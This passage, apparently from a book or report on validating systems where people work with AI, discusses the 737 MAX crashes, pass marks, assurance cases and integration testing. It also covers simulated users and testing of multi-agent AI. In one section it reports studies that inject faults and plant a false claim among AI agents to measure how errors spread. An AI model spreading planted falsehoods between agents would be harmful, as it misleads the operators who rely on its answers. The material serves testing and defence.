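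Three crews faced the movement and the warnings together. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the pilots countered several nose-down movements before the captain used the cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim. He turned the trim back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again, and they landed safely. The next crew to fly that aircraft countered more than 20 such movements over six minutes, the last few only partly, before it crashed. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the flight data suggest that the crew used the cutout switches while the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before the crash, the electric trim appears to have been on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

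The three crews each responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. A tester who recorded only whether the aircraft landed would have counted the earlier Lion Air flight as a success, even though that crew's response contradicted Boeing's assumption.

Boeing had some reason to test the movement by itself, since isolating one effect makes an experiment cleaner. The tools for a better test were also weak. By 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had reported that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. Boeing's mistake was to apply a result from a quiet simulator to a cockpit full of warnings. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider all the alerts that could accompany a fault wherever they assume that pilots will respond immediately and correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop better methods for checking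 such assumptions.

The NTSB worked from preliminary accident findings, and its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in its announcement that the recommendations did not analyse the pilots' actions. The recommendations therefore don't show that a realistic simulator test would have prevented the crashes, but such a test would have given Boeing a chance to discover that its assumption was wrong.

The practical remedy is to introduce a fault where it would arise in real use and let all its consequences reach the operator. In the triage test, that means breaking the data feed. Hiding the alerts would be easier, but it would miss the other effects a broken feed might have on the radiologist, such as delayed images, error messages and a visit from a technician.

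### Setting pass marks

O'Hara and Wachtel describe four ways to set a pass mark. They expect a validation test to combine them, because its measures range from the state of the plant to the crew's workload.

| Source of the pass mark | Example for the triage system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A quantified requirement from engineering analysis | Radiologists open a flagged scan within 10 minutes | The analysis may be wrong |
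| A benchmark system already accepted as good enough | Patients with clots wait no longer than before the software arrived | The old system may have been poor |
| Norms from many earlier evaluations | Workload ratings fall within the usual range for reading-room software | Few comparable evaluations may exist |
| Expert judgement | Senior radiologists rate how the shift handled a broken feed | Experts can share a blind spot |

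Whether a system passes can depend on whether testers compare it with current performance or with a fixed requirement. Before the software arrived at Thompson and colleagues' hospital, patients with clots waited an average of 68.9 minutes for a report during working hours. A new system that averaged 65 minutes would improve on that but fail a requirement of 60. Comparison with current performance suits a hospital deciding whether to replace what it has, but a fixed requirement is better for judging whether patients are safe. Testers should choose the standard before they see any results, because afterwards they may be tempted to prefer whichever one the system has met.

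### Who has the burden of proof

Integrated system validation starts from the hypothesis that performance is unacceptable, and the evidence has to be strong enough to reject it. O'Hara and Wachtel justify this starting point partly on statistical grounds. A small or noisy test seldom leads testers to reject the hypothesis they started from, so if they presumed the design acceptable, a weak test would help it pass.

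Suppose that a design is acceptable only if operators miss fewer than 10 per cent of critical alerts, and that a test presents ten alerts. A tester who assumes the design is acceptable and uses the usual 5 per cent significance level will reject it only if operators miss four or more. A design whose operators really miss 30 per cent of alerts would pass about 65 per cent of such tests.

A tester who presumes the design unacceptable could not approve it after only ten alerts, even if the operators caught them all. Operators who miss 10 per cent of alerts have a 35 per cent chance of catching all ten, so a perfect score is weak evidence. The tester would need 29 alerts in a row without a miss, provided that each response is independent of the others.

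The drawback of this rule is that good designs can fail small tests. O'Hara and Wachtel also concede that nuclear validation rarely yields enough data for strict statistics. Each scenario differs from the next, and skilled crews may reach a safe result by different routes, so an average can mislead. When there is too little data for statistics, they accept a documented judgement based on the margin between the observed spread of performance and the limit, and on whether the different measures agree.

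That flexibility can weaken the burden of proof. When a crew fails, O'Hara and Wachtel ask the testers to consider whether the cause was the design, the test itself or too small a sample. Any of these is possible, but a team that wants its design to pass will be tempted to blame the test or the sample. The burden of proof holds only if the design stays unapproved after an unexplained failure. They also want the validation team to be independent of the designers, which makes it harder to explain failures away.

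### Assurance cases

Even a clear pass shows only how particular people performed with the system in a particular setting. An assurance case is a structured argument that links such evidence to the broader claim that the system is acceptable for a stated use. Kapusta and colleagues propose a standard top-level claim that, when people use the system within set limits, it will do its job and add no "unacceptable risks" at any stage of its life. They write "unacceptable" because no system is free of risk, and someone has to decide how much is tolerable.

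Nobody can test a claim that wide, so the developer divides it into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to support. For the triage system, one smaller claim might be that radiologists open flagged scans in time, and the evidence might be that they did so in simulated sessions. The developer then has to explain why those sessions predict ordinary work. The explanation would be that the queue was as long as on a normal weekday, that the radiologists had the usual training, that they didn't know which cases mattered, and that the hospital will install the same version of the software. A reviewer can dispute any of these statements, and each dispute points to a further check.

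The same structure shows where the 737 MAX assessment went wrong. Boeing claimed that pilots would promptly counter an unwanted MCAS movement, and it had evidence from a simulator. Its unstated argument wrongly assumed that pilots respond to the movement in the same way whatever else is happening in the cockpit.

Kapusta and colleagues favour a single assurance case for the whole system because separate reviews can each approve their own part and miss a danger that involves more than one. In one of their examples, security testers probe a robot's software for familiar weaknesses while a safety board checks that its mechanical parts are reliable. Neither asks whether someone could place a misleading pattern in front of the camera and make the robot move dangerously. An assurance case makes this gap easier to see, but only if somebody thinks to write down the claim that the robot moves safely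 when its input is hostile.

### Why the argument is the weak link for AI agents

The argument is harder to make for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own tools and sources. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined what existing test methods assume about the system under test. They screened 26 documents, mainly from US, UK and NATO military bodies, extracted 240 testing and evaluation practices, and interviewed a dozen experts.

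Richard and colleagues found that the 240 practices rest on eight assumptions. Testers assume, for example, that repeated trials sample a stable process, that a component behaves in the full system as it did alone, and that an operator has the understanding, authority and time to step in. The researchers conclude that the properties of agentic systems weaken all eight. They place the problem in the argument that links the data to the claim, since a tester can state a clear claim and collect sound data but still have little reason to think the data describe the system in service.

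They illustrate the problem with a system that recommends how to allocate military units. One recommendation moves a maintenance unit between support areas. Another removes the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A standard method of choosing test cases would class both as unit reassignments and test only one. If the tester picks the maintenance unit's move, the result is accurate but gives no information about the dangerous recommendation.

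In the documents they reviewed, Richard and colleagues find no support for broad claims about how such a system behaves as a whole. They consider narrower claims defensible if the methods behind them mature:

- The agent is fit for one stated role under stated conditions.
- Evaluators can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks acceptable.
- Software checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before they take effect.
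- Variation from run to run stays within a measured range.

Narrow claims are easier to defend partly because they cover less. The commander who decides whether to use the system still needs an answer about the whole system, and several well-supported narrow claims can leave gaps between them. Richard and colleagues would assign each gap to a responsible owner and specify when the evidence would no longer be valid, which makes the uncertainty visible but does not reduce it.

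The review's central finding rests on reasoning, and no experiment has tested it. Richard and colleagues inferred the strain on each method from descriptions of the methods and of agentic systems. They had only public documents, so they may have missed solutions to some of these problems in classified programmes. Many of the remedies they discuss come from preprints and have not been tried in a command post.

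Richard and colleagues also leave the operator largely unassessed. Judging whether people can supervise an agent takes experiments with human participants, which their collection doesn't cover, and a measured baseline for the agent's own behaviour. They do point out that operators approve more recommendations when the system improves, and also when approving becomes a habit. A high approval rate therefore can't show that oversight works, and they recommend recording what operators reject and why.

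### What official rules require

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of military AI-enabled and autonomous systems, contains the most explicit official requirement for tests with operators. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected range of performance. They must also test whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent a bad outcome. Each programme must set out in its test strategy how it will evaluate people and machine as a team. The manual sets no general pass mark, and programmes tailor their measures to the mission.

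The manual took effect on 9 December 2024 and appears to remain in force. The department, which now uses the name Department of War, still lists it without any recorded change in *DoW Manuals & Publications*, which has entries as late as July 2026.

However, the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. Richard and colleagues report that in June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, promising rigorous testing and oversight. The programme uses AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. If those agents run on generative models, as most current agents do, the manual's specific requirements don't cover them, though the department's general rules on operational testing still apply.

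Two Department of Defense guidebooks cover the developmental testing that comes earlier. The first is the guidebook on AI-enabled systems discussed earlier. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* dates it to 27 February 2025 and lists no replacement up to April 2026. The second is the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), from September of that year. Both are advisory, so a programme that departs from them breaks no rule.

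In the nuclear industry, the main document is NUREG-0711, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide for staff who review the human factors of a plant design. O'Hara was its lead author in 1994, and the commission published a third revision in 2012. Reviewers who follow it look for integrated system validation with trained crews, realistic scenarios and performance criteria set in advance. The guide has never had the force of a regulation, so an applicant may propose another method but must then persuade the commission that it is adequate.

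Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act regulates the design instead. Providers of high-risk AI systems must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 14 doesn't prescribe a trial with operators. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand, but a provider that doesn't turn the abilities listed in Article 14 into claims to test could meet that requirement with component metrics alone.

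Article 14 is law but doesn't yet apply. Its duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force and postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

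## Testing the connections before operators take part

Testers can disprove some claims about operators before any operator takes part. If a flag takes 12 minutes to travel from the model to the screen, no radiologist can open the flagged scan within 10 minutes. Testers check the connections first, using scripts and recorded data in place of people, so they don't later blame a radiologist for missing an alert that the display failed to show.

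### Six checks

Testers begin with data formats and units. Suppose a hospital record gives a patient's weight as 154 pounds and a dosing program reads the number as kilograms. The program recommends 2.2 times the right dose, and to the doctor this looks like an ordinary dose for a heavy patient. To catch the error, the tester sends a known record through the whole chain and compares the value and unit that arrive with those that were sent. Checking only that the weight is humanly possible would miss it. Davis and colleagues give a similar example, in which the link that carries health records to a diagnostic model introduces formatting errors that change the model's output.

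Format faults don't always raise an error. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) ran AI agents through customer-service tasks using standard test software. At least 30 per cent of their pilot trials ended with malformed messages between the model and its tools, but the test software reported no error. The scores alone would have made the model look weak. After they replaced the code that assembled the messages, 600 trials ran without such a fault.

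The tester next checks for delay by recording when each scan ends and when its flag appears, with the network as busy as on a normal weekday, and looks at the slowest deliveries as well as the average. If flags arrive late, radiologists get alerts about scans they have already read and may conclude that the software is useless. Flags can also arrive too early. If a scan has not yet entered the worklist, its flag may have nothing to attach to, and if the worklist then drops the flag, the radiologist sees the scan without it.

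The tester then withholds each input in turn, or sends it late, twice or only in part. Some programs fill a gap with zero or with the last value they received. If a monitor still shows a heart rate that stopped updating ten minutes ago, the patient looks stable. If half the images from a lung scan go missing and the model analyses the rest, the radiologist sees no flag and can't tell that the model never received the images of the lower lungs. A safer system marks the scan as incomplete.

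To check the display, the tester feeds it known model outputs and compares them with what appears on the screen. If the model outputs probability as a fraction but the display treats it as a percentage, a 0.9 probability of a clot appears as 0.9 per cent, and the patient looks to the radiologist to be at almost no risk. It is also worth sending two alerts within the same second to check whether the later one overwrites the earlier one.

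Fallback is what the system does when the model fails. To test it, the tester stops the model, slows it down and restarts it. If a worklist waits for the model's result before showing a scan, radiologists won't see new scans while the model is down. A sound fallback lists every scan in order of arrival and shows a notice that triage is off. Many models belong to another company, so the test should include losing access altogether. Davis and colleagues cite Belo, an Argentine financial technology start-up that lost access to Anthropic's model Claude without warning. The loss disrupted service for more than 60 of its accounts.

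The last check is whether the logs are complete enough to reconstruct an event. A good test is to give the log of a scripted failure to someone who wasn't there, ask them what happened and compare their answer with the script. Logs often record when the model sent a flag but not whether it appeared on the operator's screen. After an incident, such a log may make it look as if the operator ignored an alert that never reached her. Clocks also need checking. The Chicago triage study lost almost a third of its scans because their timestamps were in an impossible order.

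### What frameworks and audits look for

The systems integration framework, one of four frameworks that the CDAO published in May 2024, covers five subjects. For the triage system, testers would check that a flag moves a scan up the queue (functionality) and still does so after weeks of continuous running (reliability). They would also check that the scanner, model and worklist interpret one another's data correctly (interoperability), that an update to one doesn't disturb the others (compatibility), and that an outsider can't alter or block flags (security). The section on the four frameworks in the Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems brings these subjects into developmental testing.

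Davis and colleagues list four common integration faults, taken from Winter's 2020 case study of aerospace development. The examples in the table apply them to the triage system.

| Fault | Example in the triage system | Check that could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor sequencing between components | A flag arrives before its scan and the worklist drops it | Timing and delay |
| Inadequate fail-safe margins after someone adds or removes a part | The hospital ends its practice of phoning about urgent scans, so nothing replaces the model when it stops | Fallback |
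| Improper signalling of faults | The data feed breaks and nobody receives a warning | Missing inputs |
| Unanticipated outputs from unknown inputs | Images from a new scanner lead the model to flag almost everything | Trial runs with unfamiliar data |

The list comes from work on aircraft, so it may leave out faults specific to AI. Few AI auditors look for even the listed faults. Of the 58 documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed, only 10.3 per cent assess compatibility, for example by checking that connected programs run matching versions, and 8.6 per cent assess completeness, meaning whether each part of a process has everything it needs to work.

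### Replay and fault injection

These checks need realistic data. In a replay, testers record the data that passed through the working system, such as a weekday's scans with their arrival times, and feed it to a test copy at the original pace. After a software change, they can run the same day again and compare the flags one by one. Replay suits triage better than self-driving cars, because scans arrive in much the same way whatever the software does, while recorded video of a road doesn't change when the software turns the wheel.

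Most recorded days are uneventful, so testers also cause failures on purpose. This long-established engineering practice is called fault injection. Testers run the same data twice, once without the fault and once with it, and compare the results. A test case has to state the fault, when it occurs, how the system should respond and the limit for each response.

One claim from the hazard analysis was that a person on shift reports a broken data feed within 30 minutes. Suppose the designers allow the software 5 of those minutes to display a warning. The feed then sends a small test message every minute, and the software displays a warning when three in a row fail to arrive. Scans arrive too rarely for the simplest design, which would infer a break from silence. The figures from the Chicago hospital imply that about one exam in 47 was a lung scan of the kind the model reads, so during working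 hours one arrived roughly every 100 minutes. If arrivals are random, about three-quarters of normal gaps last longer than half an hour. An alarm after 30 minutes without a scan would therefore give several false alarms a day, and one after three hours would come far too late.

The tester replays a weekday on a test copy of the system. She cuts the link between the image archive and the model at 10:00 and restores it at 10:40. A scan that shows a clot arrives at 10:12, while the link is down. The limits and results below are invented.

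| What the tester checks | Limit | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning appears on every workstation | By 10:05 | 10:03 | Pass |
| The worklist marks the 10:12 scan "not analysed" | As soon as the scan is listed | It looks like any unflagged scan | Fail |
| The scan gets its flag after the link returns | By 10:50 | 10:44, on the right patient | Pass |
| The log shows the break, the warning, the repair and the affected scan | All four, with correct times | All present | Pass |

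The system fails the case because it must meet all four limits. Until 10:44, a radiologist would have to remember the warning and work out that it applied to this scan. After the developer adds the missing mark, the tester repeats the whole case, because the repair could have broken something that worked before.

### When the parts are AI agents

A tester who cuts a data feed knows what should have passed through it because a specification defined it in advance. Richard and colleagues point out that when one AI agent delegates work to another, the connection is a message that the first agent writes during the task and the second interprets. Nobody can list the possible messages beforehand. A format check catches a garbled message but lets through a fluent instruction that is wrong. Richard and colleagues suggest fuzzing these messages, or altering many of them slightly and recording which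 changes affect the agents downstream.

Well-formed messages can also leave out information the recipient needs. In one of Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's designs, software added a warning to the tool's response when an agent repeated an action from an earlier failed attempt. The warning appeared only for exact matches, so an agent that had failed to cancel order W123 got no warning when it tried to cancel order W456, even if both orders had already shipped.

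Replay is less exact with agents. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy confirmed in a sample of tasks that the opening requests were identical byte for byte, and they set the model's randomness setting to zero. Conversations still diverged, because the provider offers no way to hold the remaining random choices constant and each reply changes what comes next. A tester who injects a fault into one such conversation can't be sure that the fault caused the difference, and needs to compare several runs with the fault to several without it.

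Outputs that are valid individually can contradict one another when an agent combines them. Richard and colleagues describe a military planning system in which separate agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan may be sound by itself, but the plans may assume different timings or different positions for the same units. Testing each agent alone can't find this fault, because it arises only when the plans are combined. Staff officers used to check such details as they coordinated their plans, but the system removes those exchanges and gives the commander one finished plan. A tester could give two agents conflicting start times for the same operation and check whether the combined plan reveals the conflict.

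Errors can also seem more credible as agents repeat them. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a single false claim among groups of agents and found that between 82 and 100 per cent of the agents came to state it or rely on it, depending on how they were connected. Once agents had adopted the claim, they abandoned it at a fitted rate of at most 2.5 per cent per round. The estimated chance that one agent's message would persuade another was 37 per cent in a decentralised group, compared with 92 per cent in a layered one. Even so, the claim reached 98 per cent of the decentralised group, because each agent could hear it from several others. An operator who saw only the final answers could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

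Agents sometimes reject or correct what they receive, and testers may be able to predict when an error will spread. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions with and without an injected error and measured how far each agent's input and output changed. If one agent passes on 80 per cent of a change and the next 50 per cent, together they pass on 40 per cent. Yu and colleagues estimated such factors for each agent, with four types of error, and combined them along the workflow to rank test conditions by how strongly an error should affect the final answer. The predicted rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the observed ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression.

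This suggests that tests of single agents can reveal something about the group if they include faulty input. However, the result comes mainly from question-answering tasks with fixed workflows, and the method as it stands would not apply to agents that choose their own partners during a task. It predicts how much the answer changes, not how likely the system is to fail.

The agent framework, the software that lets a model plan steps and use tools, affects results even when nobody injects a fault. In *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), researchers had GPT-5.5 speed up computer programs in two frameworks. The average speed-up was 9.2-fold in one and 7.8-fold in the other, although the second did better on some tasks. The experiments in *MASEval* (2026) suggest that the choice of framework matters about as much as the choice among similarly capable models. Some failures occurred only with particular combinations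 of framework and model, for instance when a framework required the model to always call a tool and this clashed with the model's usual behavior. Changing the framework is therefore a reason to repeat the integration test, even if the model stays the same.

Testers can draw some of their faults from records of past failures. Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures in 1,642 recorded runs of agent systems into 14 types, and according to *ToMAS* (2026), most arose from poor specification or coordination rather than weaknesses in the model. Richard and colleagues propose injecting faults of each type at the points where one agent hands work to another. Testers can also use the list to see which types they have missed, though it can't include failures that nobody has recorded yet.

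### Checking a claim about coordination

Developers often report that a new way of coordinating agents improves benchmark scores. Richard and colleagues warn that seven of ten recent designs had effects smaller than their own run-to-run variation, which is how much results differ when a system receives the same input again. If so, a test of the whole group of agents might not distinguish a good arrangement from a poor one. Richard and colleagues cite Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, who did not measure the variation of any of the ten designs in its original setting.

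Kaliyev and Maryanskyy measured the variation in one setup of their own. They gave 100 retail customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark to Claude Haiku 4.5. They compared two arrangements that should perform equally well on the first attempt, because the warnings that distinguish them had not yet accumulated. In one round the success rates differed by 10 percentage points, and in a second round they were equal. The combined estimate was a difference of 5 points (95% confidence interval −2 to 12). They then compared ten published gains with the upper limit of 12 points, and seven were smaller.

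The evidence doesn't support the claim as Richard and colleagues state it. The ten gains come from eight papers that used other models, tasks and measures, and Kaliyev and Maryanskyy call the comparison "not a verdict". Their threshold doesn't apply even to similar tests. The differences were close to zero with the same model on airline tasks, and ranged from about 3 to 20 points with a different model on the retail tasks, though both checks used only 30 tasks. The upper limit also depends partly on sample size and would probably fall with more tasks. Only three of the ten gains are clearly below the central estimate of 5 points.

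Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's results support caution about small gains. Two of their arrangements differed by a statistically significant 18 points in the first round, but by 3 points in the opposite direction in the second. They calculate that detecting a true gain of 5 points would take about 1,000 tasks, each attempted under both arrangements, and the public retail set contains 114. A buyer who sees a gain of a few points should ask whether anyone has repeated the test with the same model and tasks.

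### What remains unknown without operators

After the developer repairs the triage system, it passes the broken-feed case, and a warning appears on every workstation by 10:03. A radiologist reading a difficult scan may still miss the warning or mistake it for a routine network message. Another may read it and assume that a colleague has already called for help. The "not analysed" mark might prompt a radiologist to look more closely at the scan, or might lead them to think it wasn't urgent enough to analyse.

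Technical checks also cannot show when there are too many warnings. Each extra message may help the system pass another test case, but it leaves the radiologist with less attention for the others. The software used 3 of the 30 minutes that the claim allows, and nobody yet knows how many the people will need.

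## Choosing where to test: simulated users, simulators, silent trials and live use

To find out how quickly radiologists react to a warning, testers could watch them in a quiet room with recorded scans, in a full copy of the reading room or in the hospital itself. They could also have a language model play the user at first and bring in people later. Settings closer to real work generally cost more, and faults in them can do more harm, so it makes sense to start with the cheaper settings and move to more realistic ones when a question requires them.

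| Setting | What it can reveal | What it misses | Cost | Risk it creates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users: software plays the person | How the AI copes with many kinds of request | How real people phrase things, lose patience or misjudge advice | Low | Unjustified confidence |
| Desk exercise: real people work through cases on paper or a plain screen | Whether people understand the output and what they would decide | Time pressure, interruptions, habit | Low to moderate | Little beyond lost time |
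| Hidden person: a tester secretly plays the AI | How people respond to chosen advice and errors, even before the AI exists | The AI's own errors and speed | Moderate | Deception, which calls for ethical approval and a debriefing |
| Full simulator: a working copy of the workplace | Detection, workload, teamwork and recovery in emergencies | Real consequences, habits that form over months | High | Wrong lessons if the copy is poor |
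| Silent trial: the AI runs on live data but staff don't see its output | Data faults, number of alerts, accuracy on local cases | How staff react | Moderate | Data leaks, and warnings that nobody acts on |
| Supervised live use | How people really use the system | Rare events and faults too dangerous to cause on purpose | High | Harm to real people |

### Completeness and fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a test setting matches real use in the respects that affect performance. O'Hara and Wachtel judge a test facility on three properties. Completeness is how much of the interface it includes. Physical fidelity concerns the appearance and layout of alarms, displays, controls and workstations. Functional fidelity concerns behaviour over time: how the displays respond, how people move between them, and how accurately the simulated process follows the real one.

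A mock-up of the triage software that shows only the alert window is incomplete, because radiologists at work also have a phone and a queue of other scans. If the window is twice its real size, physical fidelity is poor, and radiologists will probably notice alerts sooner than they would in the hospital. If the screen looks right but always lists the same 20 scans, functional fidelity is poor, because the queue never grows while a radiologist hesitates, so hesitating has no consequences. Boeing's 737 MAX simulator was incomplete because it left out the warnings that a faulty sensor would have set off.

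Some parts of a simulation can be simpler than others. O'Hara and Wachtel want high fidelity and completeness in the main control room but accept less at remote stations, depending on how important the actions there are to safety, how complex they are, and how much the test depends on their timing. By the same reasoning, a tester could play the hospital ward on the phone if they take as long to answer as the real ward does.

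### From the claim to the setting

A workable rule is to list everything that could make the claim false, rule out any setting that lacks one of those things, and choose the cheapest and safest of the rest. If no setting has them all, the tester has to combine evidence from several and state the assumptions behind that combination in the assurance case. Here is the rule applied to the four claims from the hazard analysis.

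| Claim | What could make it false | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists open at least 95 per cent of flagged scans within 10 minutes | A busy queue, interruptions, earlier false alerts | Full simulator, then supervised live use |
| Unflagged scans with clots wait at most 5 minutes longer than before | Reading habits that change over weeks | Supervised live use |
| On clots that the model misses, radiologists' miss rate rises by at most 2 percentage points | Less careful reading of unflagged scans | Reading test with selected scans, with and without the AI |
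| Someone reports a broken data feed within 30 minutes | A warning that goes unnoticed among other work | Full simulator |

The third claim is hard to test in the hospital because the cases are too rare there. At Thompson and colleagues' hospital, the model would miss a clot only about once in 3,300 exams, or once every five to seven days. Detecting a change of 2 percentage points would take thousands of such cases, and the hospital would supply 50 to 70 a year. In a reading test, 40 radiologists could each read 50 of these scans in a few sessions. The drawback is that a radiologist who sees so many clots in an afternoon may start looking harder than usual.

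### Simulated users

When people use a system by talking to it, testers can have a language model play the user. They give the model a role, a goal and some facts, pass its messages to the system being tested, and score the outcome.

Bean and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with simulated patients. They gave a model one of the scenarios and the questions that participants had answered, and told it to play the patient and consult one of the three chatbots. They ran each combination of scenario and chatbot ten times, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3 per cent of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time. The corresponding figures for real users were below 44.2 and 34.5 per cent.

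The simulated patients also varied far less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. Their results did not show which scenarios real people would find hard. If real scores had risen point for point with simulated ones, the line relating them would have had a slope of 1. The slope was between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action, depending on the chatbot, and zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. The margins of error are wide because there were only ten scenarios per chatbot, but even the top of the widest margin is well below 1.

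In choosing a course of action, the simulated patients scored about the same as the models did when given the full scenario directly (56.3 per cent), so the simulation left out nearly all the difficulty that real users added. In naming conditions, the models scored 94.9 per cent when given the full scenario, and the simulation reproduced a little over half of the drop from that score seen with real users.

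AI customer-service agents also tend to do better with simulated users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, then tested the same agent on the same tasks with 31 user simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. The simulated customers gave order numbers and other details early, stayed polite, and often tried a different approach when a conversation went badly, where a person would complain. Short messages made up 29.0 per cent of those from people and 1.0 per cent of those from GPT-4o. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people. The human customers were also playing a part, so real customers with their own money at stake might differ even more from simulated ones.

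Simulation can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks on which an agent's success rate with simulated customers averaged 50 per cent. With US participants it averaged 45.2 per cent, but the gap was larger on some tasks. The agent succeeded with 30.8 per cent of people on tasks where it had failed with every simulated customer, and with 39.0 per cent on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60 per cent. Chance explains some of these differences, because the researchers had sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each.

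The averages also hid differences between speakers of different dialects. The agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulation was less accurate for the second group. The agent's success rate also depended on which model simulated the customer. On the full set of retail tasks, it rose from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent when one Claude model replaced another.

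According to *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), real users change plans, lose focus and leave after an assistant fails, while simulators tend to carry on and sometimes reach a success that a real user would never have waited for. Prompting doesn't easily fix this. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real purchase outcomes and found that extra instructions almost removed the simulator's average bias but barely reduced its failure to disengage as real customers did.

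Running several simulators and checking whether they agree can't reveal errors they all share. In *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026), six models answered 60 survey questions as residents of 12 countries, and about 58 per cent of the variance in their errors was common to all six. The figure comes from survey answers and may not apply to conversations with an assistant, though nothing about conversation makes shared errors less likely.

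### Where simulated users are useful

The most favourable results for simulated users come from comparing one assistant with another. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people used nine models for maths tutoring or document writing, and then rated them. Ratings from a simulator with a basic prompt correlated with the human ratings at 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. Adding a profile of each user, with details such as their message length and maths knowledge, raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. The simulation cost less than 3 per cent as much as the human evaluation.

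Dou and colleagues drew those profiles from the human conversations that the simulator was meant to reproduce, so the method still depended on a human study. Reusing the profiles to test new models, as Dou and colleagues did with 18 assistants, saves the cost of further human studies. A good correlation is also weak evidence of accurate absolute levels. A simulator could rank nine assistants correctly and still make each look safer than it is.

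Special training may improve simulators further. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), trained simulators gave ratings closer to the human ratings in the same collection than prompted simulators did. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) re-created 55 past live experiments from a food-recommendation platform, giving each simulated user only information from before the experiment. Its simulator matched the real outcomes more closely than the other methods tested, but the outcome measured was the number of pages people visited, which is only distantly related to safety.

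How human a simulator seems is a poor guide to whether its results can be trusted. *DischargeBench* (2026) used simulated patients to test an AI that explains discharge instructions, after two emergency physicians had talked to 48 of them and rated their realism. Such a check can expose an absurd simulator. But the usual test of human likeness for simulated search users, which asks whether a classifier can tell them from people, may reveal little about their usefulness. *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.09) between the results of that test and whether the simulated users ranked search systems correctly. Comparing specific behaviour of simulated and real users, such as how far down the results they clicked, worked better (0.43).

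Simulated users are more reliable when the aim is to find faults. *VeriSim* (2026) adds communication problems to simulated patients, which lowered one medical model's score from 78.4 to 62.8. A developer can act on that drop without knowing how often real patients are so hard to follow. A good score under the same conditions would be weaker evidence, because real patients may be difficult in ways that nobody programmed.

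Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard cases. If the agents rank differently with people, the simulated result shouldn't decide which one to deploy. Human data can also correct a simulator. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi measured the shared error on each question in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for five others, which cut the average error from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. An error of 13 points would still be far too large for most safety claims.

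### Real people with a pretend AI

A desk exercise is an inexpensive way to test with real people. Testers show operators a case and the AI's output, and ask what they would do. This is usually enough to find wording that people misread, but it can't show what people do when they are busy.

Testers can fake the AI itself. In a Wizard of Oz test, a hidden person types the answers while participants believe they are using a machine. This lets a team test an idea before building the model, but the hidden person is slower than software and makes human mistakes. If the output is short, testers can write it beforehand instead. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and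 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3 per cent of the time when the rating was correct and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

Scripting the advice let the researchers choose which cases came with wrong advice, which they couldn't have done with a real model. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead experts. But because the radiologists were responding to an invented product that was wrong in 30 per cent of the later cases, it is weak evidence of how often a particular product will mislead them.

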